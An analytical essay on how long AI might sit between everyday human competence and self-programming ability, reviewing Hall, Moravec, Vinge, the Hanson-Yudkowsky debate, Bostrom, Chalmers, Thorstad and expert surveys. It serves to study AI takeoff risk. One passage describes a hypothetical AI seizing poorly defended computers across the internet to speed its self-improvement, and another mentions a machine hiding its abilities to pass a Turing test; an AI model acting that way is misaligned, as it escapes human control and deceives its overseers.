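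Moravec's fourth generation of robots would have superhuman reasoning from the start. In 2008 he expected robots to surpass human intelligence well before 2050, and mass-produced robot scientists to have made most of the discoveries known by then. With human-level robots arriving by 2040, that leaves perhaps ten years at most for machines that have everyday competence but still need human researchers. His long phase consists mostly of machines that are useful but less capable than an ordinary adult.

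### Hall's diahuman phase

Hall divided the development of AI into four phases in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hypohuman AI is below the human range, and diahuman AI is crossing it. Epihuman AI is just above the ability of any individual person, and one hyperhuman AI would be as productive as the whole human race. Hall avoided the phrase "human-equivalent" because different abilities cross the human range at different times. Computers had already passed people at chess, for example, but not at reading and writing.

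Hall described the start of the diahuman phase in *AI: Summing up*, an essay for the Foresight Institute. He thought that programmers could already build the equivalent of a "dull but functional human" with a major effort and the techniques behind self-driving cars. It would handle as wide a range of tasks like driving as a very dull person could, but people would have to write new programs for any new task.

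Hall used floor sweeping to illustrate what was missing. He guessed that engineers could build a machine that watched someone sweep a room and then repeated the same strokes in that room, as long as nobody moved the furniture. To get further into the phase, a machine with no built-in knowledge of sweeping would have to watch a lot of it and work out how to sweep a room it had never seen. It would be inferring a program from what it saw, without a programmer writing it. By the end of the phase, AIs would also decide for themselves what they needed to learn, as the brightest people do.

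That last ability is close to what self-programming AI needs, but a machine could choose its own reading and still be unable to design a better machine.

Hall never said how long the phase would last. He saw at least a 50% chance that AIs would learn by imitation and careful verbal coaching by 2020, but didn't expect one that could educate itself by reading Wikipedia. In another essay for the Foresight Institute, *Singularity, part 4*, he guessed that within the next decade researchers would find the "secret trick" that lets a mind extend itself. In the 2020s, robots would then learn new tasks the way people do, and by 2030 AI would begin to put significant pressure on the economy. He called these dates speculation. Since he thought that AI was already entering the phase in 2007, they suggest it would last about two decades.

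### Cheap machines that never improve

Hall didn't expect diahuman AI to change human life much unless the phase lasted long enough for human-equivalent robots to become much cheaper than human labour.

His reasoning depends on a figure he used repeatedly. He took Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, to mean that the same program on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times faster after ten years. So a human-level AI that never improved its own software could, a decade later, take a college course in ten minutes, write a book in two or three hours and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. (He also had it reading an average book in one second, but a second at that speed is only 17 minutes of human reading.)

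A thousandfold increase in speed also cuts the cost of each piece of work a thousandfold. Suppose a machine can do the job of a clerk who earns $50,000 a year, but costs $10 million a year to run. No employer would want it. Ten years later the same machine, with no new abilities, costs $10,000 a year, and employers have a strong reason to replace the clerk. A long intermediate period could therefore transform the labour market even if AI research made no progress. Hall assumed the period probably wouldn't last long enough for this to happen.

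### Whether a machine can learn without limit

In *Self-improving AI*, published the same year as the book, Hall asked whether unlimited self-improvement is possible. Many AI researchers thought it wasn't and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because programs meant to improve themselves, such as Lenat's Eurisko, had always stopped making progress.

Hall asked whether learning has a threshold above which a mind can keep improving itself without limit, and whether people are above it. He compared this to the threshold of complexity that separates calculating machines that can do only particular jobs from universal ones, which can run any program given enough time and memory.

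He began with the case against. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Human learning slows in adulthood, and no person has undergone runaway self-improvement. He also raised a theoretical objection. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lets it draw conclusions from limited evidence. Stronger assumptions speed up learning but narrow what the learner can discover, so any learner fast enough to be useful might get stuck.

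On the other side, Hall cited Solomonoff's mathematical method of prediction, which can find any regularity in a string of data. No computer can run it exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Hall also thought that evolution faces the same ever-growing search that defeated early learning programs, which should have stopped it at single-celled life. Since it didn't stop there, Hall reasoned, evolution must have some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might be able to copy.

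Hall also argued from human history. Neanderthals had brains 10% bigger than those of modern humans, but their technology stayed about the same for 100,000 years. Modern humans replaced them within about 6,000 years of arriving in Europe. He thought such a large difference required a difference in kind, and that a general ability to learn would explain it.

Hall found the scientific community the most convincing case. Individual scientists forget things, grow old and become attached to bad ideas, but science as a whole has overcome one wrong theory after another, and he saw no upper limit on what it could learn. Scientists' different biases help, because if one person's assumptions lead nowhere, someone else's may fit the problem.

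This is decent evidence that a community can keep learning for a long time, but a few centuries of science can't show that there is no limit. The argument is also about communities rather than individuals. Hall suggested that the average person might fall just below the threshold, and put the IQ needed for research at about 140. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one at 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists.

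### Four reasons for delay

Hall then gave four reasons not to be alarmed about a sudden takeoff.

The first was the cost of hardware. He thought that in 2007 only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, and these cost millions of dollars and were already in use for other work. Even IBM's Blue Gene, running full time, would be equivalent to only one ordinary person.

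His second reason was that AI was particularly bad at writing programs, so he predicted that "early human-level AIs will be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", though he thought a properly designed AI could eventually program better than a person of similar ability. He was extrapolating from the state of the field in 2007, and developments in the 2020s counted heavily against his prediction.

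Third, people need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in any field, including AI programming. Fourth, even if scientists had a complete theory of the mind, programmers would need years to implement it. Their first attempts would have gaps and errors, and would need much more computing power than the mature software.

Hall had been less relaxed a year earlier. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), he argued that a company would readily pay a million dollars for a good artificial decision-maker, and that a million dollars already bought enough computing power to run an efficient AI. "We only need to know how to program it," he wrote. He thought the breakthroughs needed for a program that learns by itself could easily come within a decade, and that runaway AI might be the first of the big technological dangers to arrive. The two views are compatible if early AI software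 is very inefficient, but the 2006 article would not lead a reader to expect a long wait.

The reasons also don't all apply to the intermediate period. Slow engineering delays the first human-level AI, but it lengthens the period after that only if the next steps need new theories too. Tim Tyler made a similar point in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, a reply to the version of the argument in *Beyond AI*. He accepted that early AIs might work as secretaries and truck drivers, but said that people who expect a fast takeoff could count those years as coming before it. That defends the prediction of a fast takeoff, but it also concedes the intermediate period.

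### Talent, speed and copies

Hall's argument depends heavily on the IQ threshold, which has very little support. He took the figure of 140 from a web page about IQ scores. He said it matched the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers, but on the usual scale only about one person in 260 scores 140 or more, and the top 1% begins at about 135.

More importantly, the share of people who do research depends on how many research jobs society pays for. If it paid for twice as many, the same reasoning would lower the IQ threshold to about 131, although the research would be no easier. Hall admitted in his footnotes that scientists are not simply the brightest 1%, and that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. IQ also only ranks people against each other, so it doesn't measure how much AI progress separates a machine at 100 from one at 140, and that distance determines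 how long the period lasts.

Some differences in talent surely matter, though. Vinge, whose forecast was otherwise the opposite of Hall's, asked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) whether a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. He suspected it would have to be rewired first.

It is unclear whether an ordinary adult is like the dog in this comparison. Speed and numbers help most when good results are easy to tell from bad ones. A mediocre programmer who can run a thousand experiments and keep the best one may do as well as a brilliant programmer who runs ten. AI research includes work of this kind, but it also includes work where the hard part is recognising which question is worth asking, and speed helps much less there.

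Copying is a stronger objection to Hall's case. He wrote in *Beyond AI* that the first AI computer scientist would add only one scientist to the field. Tyler replied that people could clone it, which they can't do with a human researcher. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, argued that if human effort is enough to produce AI, a large population of sped-up AIs could rapidly produce several further rounds of improvement.

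Copying also weakens the argument from expertise. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, noted that speech-recognition programs took months or years to train, but each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Only the first AI programmer would need a decade to become an expert. At a thousand times human speed, that decade would take less than four days, although any real-world experiments would still take their usual time.

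Hall could draw a good reply from his own paper. He wanted a community because its members think differently, and a thousand copies of one program would share the same blind spots. But he also held that people build up their general biases through experience. If so, a company could recover some of the variety by giving the copies different educations.

Hall's assumption about hardware limits the remaining delay. He estimated that about a thousand top people worked on the central problems of AI, and that an epihuman AI equal to a thousand very bright people could improve itself about as fast as the field was already improving AI. If costs fall a thousandfold over ten years, a thousand machines that can each do a research scientist's job become affordable about a decade after the first one does, so the need for a whole community adds at most about a decade. Any longer delay has to come from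 the step between ordinary competence and research talent, for which Hall had only the IQ figure.

### The price of a fixed ability

Hall's figure of a thousandfold fall in cost per decade was much too low for the kind of AI that companies actually built. Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of matching GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions had been falling about 40-fold a year. Across several tests and levels of performance, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

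| Annual fall in price | Time to become 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (Hall) | 10 years |
| 9-fold | 3.1 years |
| 40-fold | 1.9 years |
| 900-fold | 1 year |

The comparison is inexact. Hall kept the software fixed and let only the hardware improve, while Epoch AI kept performance fixed, so its figures include the effects of better software, smaller models and competition between sellers. Epoch AI also warned that the fastest price falls were recent and might not last. Answering a test question is also very different from doing a job. And a lower price per answer lets a buyer run more copies of a model, but doesn't necessarily make any copy run faster.

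Even so, the difference is large enough to change two of Hall's conclusions. If the price of a research-level AI fell around 40-fold a year, the wait for an affordable community of them would shrink from ten years to two. Cheap machines could also affect the economy even if the intermediate period were short, since at that rate an office AI that cost 200 times a clerk's salary could undercut the clerk within about a year and a half. Robot bodies wouldn't get cheaper as quickly, because better software doesn't lower the price of motors and batteries.

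### Vinge's "shortly after"

Forecasts made in 1993 by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a long phase seem very unlikely. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

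Vinge's famous "shortly after" begins with superhuman AI, so it covers a later interval than the intermediate period. But he also expected the intermediate period to be short. He had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a more intelligent one "shortly thereafter". He imagined researchers being surprised while adjusting a few settings on a model that had never done anything interesting before, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two later.

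His case was more analogy than argument. Humans can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that did this much faster still would bring an equally large change, and they could use their abilities to create even more intelligent machines. Hall drew on the same period of evolution but concluded that there was a threshold ordinary people might not reach. Neither man could measure how far above ordinary competence the threshold was.

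Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. He forecast that this would happen before machines matched people in general ability, and therefore before the intermediate period starts.

Vinge largely agreed with Moravec about hardware. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain. But Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought human-level machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

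This makes slow software much less reassuring than Hall thought. If computing power doubles every year and the software is five years late, the first human-level program can run at about 32 times human speed, or as 32 copies, on the day it works. If the software is ten years late, the figure is about a thousand. Hardware would get cheaper while poor programming held up the software, so the delay Hall expected from expensive hardware would pass before the program worked.

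Vinge also considered how he might be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most people thought, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. He expected that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because designing better chips would become too complicated for people and nobody would be able to automate the work. People would have very powerful computers and would probably see the period as a golden age, but no machine would ever take over improving itself.

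## The dispute over whether the step would be short, from 2008

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how quickly a generally intelligent machine could improve itself. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is slang for an extremely fast takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, while Hanson expected decades.

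Much of this dispute is about what happens after the intermediate period, but some of the arguments bear on how long the period would last.

### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's main argument was that, so far, the processes that produced improvements had hardly improved themselves. Natural selection produced increasingly complex animals using the same few mechanisms. People built up science and technology with much the same brains as the first farmers. He called the unchanging part a "protected level". An AI that could rewrite all its own code would have no such level, so each improvement could make it better at finding the next.

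*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares AI self-improvement to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total paid out grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the holding grows exponentially, dy/dt = my. For example, a $100 bond at 10% pays out $500 over fifty years, but reinvesting the interest each year turns the $100 into about $11,700.

Yudkowsky thought an AI rewriting itself would either run out of improvements quickly or grow explosively. Steady, moderate growth would require diminishing returns to cancel the feedback almost exactly, which he thought unlikely. One reader objected that the growth rate *m* in his bond equation can have any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast. That is true of the bond equation, but Yudkowsky said he wasn't predicting any particular curve.

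Hanson asked why tools hadn't already done this. He imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help its staff build better tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was a plan the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is similar, a few clever ideas won't be enough for a single system to get ahead of everyone else quickly.

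Yudkowsky replied that the feedback in Engelbart's case was too weak. Better tools helped the team, but the brains using them stayed the same.

Whether one system races ahead matters mostly after the intermediate period. But if ability has many separate parts, a machine that can do a clerk's job may still lack thousands of those needed for research, which would make the period longer. Machines could also gain the parts in an order people don't expect, with those for programming first.

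Hanson's own forecast implies that the period would be very short. He expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, computer copies of individual human brains. Scanning an AI researcher should be no harder than scanning a clerk, so machines with everyday competence and machines that can do AI research would arrive almost together, even if the economy took decades to change.

### When an AI could do AI theory

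Hanson also argued that an AI could have complete access to its own code and still lack the judgement to improve it. A broadly capable AI could be in this position, since most adults would be no use at AI research even with permission to edit anything. Yudkowsky agreed that a weak AI would fail to improve itself, and compared it to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. So both men accepted that there could be a stage at which AI can't usefully improve itself, but they disagreed about when it would end.

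In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the real explosion once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it. He thought this would happen around when the AI's design could handle whatever humans handle, which implies a very short intermediate period. But he described this as a feeling he didn't trust, and said he had no better basis for the estimate.

One of his readers said that waiting for an AI able to rewrite a textbook might give people years or decades of warning. Another, Aron, pointed out that an AI could do everything a modern human can and still be unable to improve itself, since humans had yet to show that they could engineer intelligence. Someone replied that it made little sense to imagine building machines superior to people that couldn't improve themselves, because building them already involves improving them. That reply doesn't work if people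 do the improving, as they would during the intermediate period.

Yudkowsky also described how a long wait could end early. Suppose an AI is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself, but that would still cut fifty years to five, or less if the early improvements sped up the later ones. This scenario requires an AI that is already making some progress by itself, so it would shorten the last part of the period rather than remove it.

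### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the disagreement as a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. If ten equally good researchers work on a system and each unit of improvement takes five researcher-years, the system improves by two units a year.

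The feedback begins when the system supplies some of the effort. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the formula as dI/dt = O(I)/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. He showed that constant recalcitrance makes growth exponential, while recalcitrance that rises in line with intelligence makes it nearly linear. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so growth is faster than exponential.

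In a small example, the system's intelligence, I, starts at 1. Outside researchers supply one unit of effort throughout, and the system supplies effort equal to its own intelligence, so optimization power is 1 + I. The starting recalcitrance is the value at which, in Bostrom's case, the outside researchers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The other two cases use the same starting value.

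| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | about 2,150 years |

The three assumptions give fairly similar times for the first doubling of intelligence, but very different times for a thousandfold increase. Recalcitrance therefore matters a great deal for what follows the intermediate period, but much less for the length of the period itself if a small increase in intelligence is enough to turn an AI clerk into an AI researcher. Benthall noted that Bostrom gave no units for measuring intelligence, so we can't use the formula to determine whether that step is a doubling or something much larger.

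Bostrom justified falling recalcitrance by saying that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that the effort had not been constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the usual rate rose eighteenfold. He also denied that a computer with twice the hardware is twice as intelligent. I think Thorstad is right about Bostrom's evidence, and without that evidence the top row of the table has little support.

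Bostrom also sorted takeoffs by length. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was much more likely than a slow one. Takeoff starts at roughly human level, so a fast one would leave at most a few days in which machines match people but can't yet improve themselves. We can infer less about the length of this period from a slow takeoff, because the decades could come before or after self-programming AI. The intermediate period could also begin years before takeoff, because everyday competence requires less than human-level AI.

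Benthall added that some kinds of self-improvement have hard limits. A program can't improve on a perfectly calculated prediction or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to interact with the world to get better data. These limits would affect the intermediate period only if a machine with everyday competence were already close to them, and Benthall gave no reason to think it would be.

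### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky thought that the gap between the "village idiot" and Einstein was tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds. He noted that the best training in clear thinking then available could not turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, and concluded that a few small genetic differences matter more than all the self-help books of the twentieth century. If AI progress depends on similarly small design changes, machines should cross the human range very quickly.

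*Making or breaking a thinking machine*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, rejects the reasoning behind the conclusion that AI won't "spend years being employable but cognitively limited". Two cars of the same model can have very different top speeds because one has a blocked fuel line, but clearing the blockage doesn't teach anyone to build a faster car. Similar brains may likewise differ in ability because of small faults, which would tell engineers little about how to get from one level of ability to the next.

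Grace (2015) found in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov, the world champion, and that backgammon programs took about two. Her chart of chess progress came from an article written before about 1993, so its last part was a projection, though it turned out roughly right. She inferred that general AI would also take some time to get from the least demanding minimum-wage work to AI research.

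AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measured the same thing with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. It defined the human range as running from 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the highest rating on record. Programs took about 49 years to cross that range, gaining roughly 42 points a year. Companion pages from 2020 cover English draughts, Go, StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories.

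| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The intermediate period covers only part of the human range, from an ordinary adult to a capable AI researcher, but chess programs took 21 years to cross about 60% of the human range in chess. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a program rated 1631 in 1984 and finds that programs on ordinary computers had passed the best humans by 2005.

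How fast a crossing looks also depends on the start and end points someone picks. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, notes that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children despite large head starts to beating everyone. But they took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the best players in the world.

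*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* has a similar example, in which an AI's IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices the rise from 5 to 15, but the rise from 66 to 200 changes the world completely. At that rate, an AI would get from 100 to 140, the level Hall thought research required, in less than four months. IQ doesn't really work this way, but the example shows how steady progress could produce a very short intermediate period.

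Grace also gave reasons why general AI might improve faster than chess programs did. Doubling the hardware added 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, whereas she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. She reasoned that brain size varies by about 10% between people and correlates at about one third with intelligence, so doubling it might raise intelligence by about two standard deviations. She converted this to Elo points using a figure from a book that didn't justify it. If her estimate is roughly right, crossing the chess range would take about seven doublings for a system that scales like a brain, and between 35 and 69 for a traditional chess program.

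The long crossings are good evidence that machines don't have to pass through the human range very quickly, but much weaker evidence that modern AI will take decades to do it. People wrote most of the rules in the chess programs by hand, while the sudden improvement in Go and the quick crossing on ImageNet came from neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's AI. ImageNet is a narrow test, though, and Grace had already listed narrow perceptual tasks among the exceptions.

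### Chimpanzees and companies

Yudkowsky's other evidence for a sudden jump came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he attributed the difference to a series of improvements that each led to the next, rather than to a single one. If AI development contains a similar jump, a machine could go from below everyday competence to research ability and skip the intermediate period.

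The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took Hanson's side in a 2018 post, replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for being good at science, so simple changes that would have helped could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are constantly looking for useful abilities, so they should find such changes early and progress should be smoother. Yudkowsky granted that deliberately training for general ability would change the curve of progress, but didn't think this made gradual progress the likely outcome.

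Christiano's reply weakens the case for a jump, but it doesn't imply a long intermediate period. AI companies have an especially strong reason to want help with programming and AI research. If they train for those abilities first, self-programming AI could arrive soon after everyday competence, or before it, without a jump.

### Mediocre before great

Christiano also argued that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, as Turing had. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, one neutron produces about a thousand in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction can grow without limit.

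The Astral Codex Ten essay questioned the comparison between neutrons and improvements to AI. Neutrons disappear, but an AI keeps its improvements, so even one that improved itself slowly would eventually make significant progress. The essay also disputed the idea that AI must be able to do all of AI research before it can do most of it. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for a few problems. As AI took over more tasks, each breakthrough would need fewer hours of human work, until it needed none.

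The evidence on this point favours Christiano. The essay's example of an AI that helped researchers a little was Codex, a programming system OpenAI released in 2021. Five years later, AI was doing much more of the work, but people were still directing it, so partial automation has lasted years rather than a month.

Automation as a whole could be slow without the intermediate period lasting years, because partial automation can begin long before machines reach everyday competence. If AI already does 95% of AI research when machines reach that level, the remaining wait might be short.

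In his best-known forecast, Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years. Yudkowsky replied that regulation could keep useful machines off the market, so people might not be able to buy a self-driving car before AI destroyed the world. If he is right, an intermediate period could pass without showing up in economic statistics. The forecast is also a poor guide to the period's length, because self-programming AI could arrive before, during or after the four-year doubling.

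### From AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in steps in 2010. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI would lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++.

The intermediate period, if it exists, falls mainly within Chalmers's first step, from AI to AI+. His argument for this step relies on the premise that the method that produced the first AI can be improved further. People could make those improvements, so the step doesn't require AI that can program itself. Repeated self-improvement comes in the second step, for which he proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the last,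 a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations. At six months each, that is more than 36 years, so the generations would need to get much shorter for this to be an explosion.

Thorstad doubted that such growth would last. One of his reasons was that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argued that using AI as the researcher wouldn't solve this, because the easy discoveries would still run out.

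Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of this objection. He argued that natural selection applied roughly constant pressure to human ancestors, and each further increase in intelligence doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer. He also asked why the easy improvements should run out at around human level instead of far above it. Neither point shows that AI research will stay easy, but the second makes it hard to argue from diminishing returns to a long intermediate period. Thorstad allowed that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The eighteenfold rise in chip research means that the necessary effort doubled about every ten years, which wouldn't delay a short step by much.

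Thorstad also pointed out that exponential increases in computing power had produced only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. Yudkowsky's explanation for chess was that the computer Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves, while Kasparov understood the game's patterns. An AI that found such patterns might get much more from the same hardware. Steady gains may also be enough to end the intermediate period, since that only requires a machine that can do what human researchers already do.

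Physical limits, another of Thorstad's reasons, can't keep machines below that level forever, because human brains already reach it. Bottlenecks are more relevant. If people still do a tenth of AI research at their old speed, AI can't speed up the field by more than a factor of ten, even if it does everything else instantly.

Thorstad's objection to one of Chalmers's examples also supports a longer period. Chalmers had compared Turing with an average person, and said that a small difference in design ability explained why Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If these abilities can differ this much in people, a machine could match an ordinary adult at everything else and still be very bad at AI research. But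 a machine trained mainly to program could design better AI before it could handle everyday tasks such as getting a billing error corrected.

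## What experts answered when asked for both dates, 2009–2026

Most surveys of AI experts include a question about when machines will match people. Far fewer cover what happens after that, and none of the main ones uses the exact milestones that begin and end the intermediate period. The closest substitutes are pairs of similar milestones, such as AI that can do a shop worker's job and AI that can do an AI researcher's job.

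### Subtracting one median from another

Survey reports usually give the median answer to each question, which is the middle one when the answers are in order. The obvious way to get an interval is to subtract one median date from the other, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose three experts give these dates:

| | Everyday competence | Self-programming AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
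| Second expert | 2040 | 2060 | 20 years |
| Third expert | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |
| Median of the column | 2040 | 2051 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2040 and 2051, are 11 years apart, but the median gap between each expert's two dates is one year. The 2040 date comes from the second expert and the 2051 date from the third, so no expert forecast an 11-year gap.

With averages, unlike medians, the difference between the two dates always equals the average gap between each person's two answers. The average dates here are 2040 and about 2047, so the average gap is just over seven years. But one answer of "in 5,000 years" can greatly distort an average, so researchers generally prefer medians.

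Researchers need both dates from the same person to calculate the median gap. In the largest surveys, they put some of the most useful questions to different people, so they can't calculate individual gaps from those answers.

### Nobel prizes and Turing tests

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) got several dates from each of the 21 people they questioned at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad rather than specialised abilities. They asked when AI would pass a Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, do Nobel-quality science and become superhuman.

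The third-grade milestone is somewhat below everyday competence, and a machine that does Nobel-quality science could probably do AI research. The time between the two milestones is therefore a rough estimate of the intermediate period, and probably an overestimate.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that all the participants put superhuman AI last or level with another milestone, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. Two participants' views suggest that a machine could do Nobel-quality science before it could pass the Turing test. One expected the science to be easier because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass the test. The other said that both need the same kinds of intelligence, but the test also requires the machine to fake human irrationality and emotion.

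AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives the median dates for passing a Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. destinyland's Slashdot post *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* reports that seven participants expected AI to produce Nobel-quality work within 20 years, and five of the seven expected superhuman AI to arrive at the same time. Those five expected almost no delay between the two, but their answers don't show how long AI would take to get from ordinary human ability to Nobel-quality work.

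AI Impacts warned that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. Most of the attendees surveyed thought an extra $100 billion a year would make little difference, because progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some thought the money would slow the field down. These judgements look poor now, given the enormous spending that accompanied AI's progress in the 2020s.

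### Two years or thirty

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about an interval directly, which avoids the problem with medians. In their survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), they defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that such AI exists and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty.

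Bostrom reported the results in *Superintelligence*. The median answers were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years and 75% within thirty. A constant chance of 5% a year would give almost the same figures, 10% and 79%, and would make superintelligence more likely than not after about 13.5 years. Participants among the 100 most cited AI researchers gave lower median answers, 5% within two years and 50% within thirty.

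The choice of participants matters a great deal. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents were from the most-cited group. The largest group, 72 people, had attended an AGI conference, and AGI researchers were also the most willing to reply.

Neither 13 nor 30 years is an estimate of the intermediate period. Müller and Bostrom's interval ends when machines are far better than any person, and a machine could do all of AI research well before then, which makes the interval too long. But the interval also begins only when machines can do most professions, which need training, and this late start shortens it. The survey doesn't show which error is larger.

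### From the shop to the laboratory

Jobs are the best stand-ins for the two ends of the intermediate period. A shop assistant, for example, has to talk to customers, handle goods and deal with odd requests, mostly without specialist training. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various jobs (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The median dates were 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail work and 2053 for surgery.

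Participants also gave dates for the job of AI researcher, which they put later than surgery, so the median dates for shop work and AI research were more than 22 years apart. This long gap fits Hall's picture of machines that drive trucks before they can program. But it is the difference between two medians, and the dates are for outperforming people, which is harder than matching them.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. In 2023, participants gave at least an even chance that AI could fine-tune a language model by 2028. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is a routine part of AI research. Participants therefore expected machines to do some of the work of AI research before the date the 2016 group had given for shop work.

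Answers to two broader questions show how much the wording matters. Some participants gave a date for high-level machine intelligence, which in these surveys means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others gave a date for when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table combines figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report on the survey edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

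| Year of survey | 50% chance of machines better at every task | 50% chance that every job is automatable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

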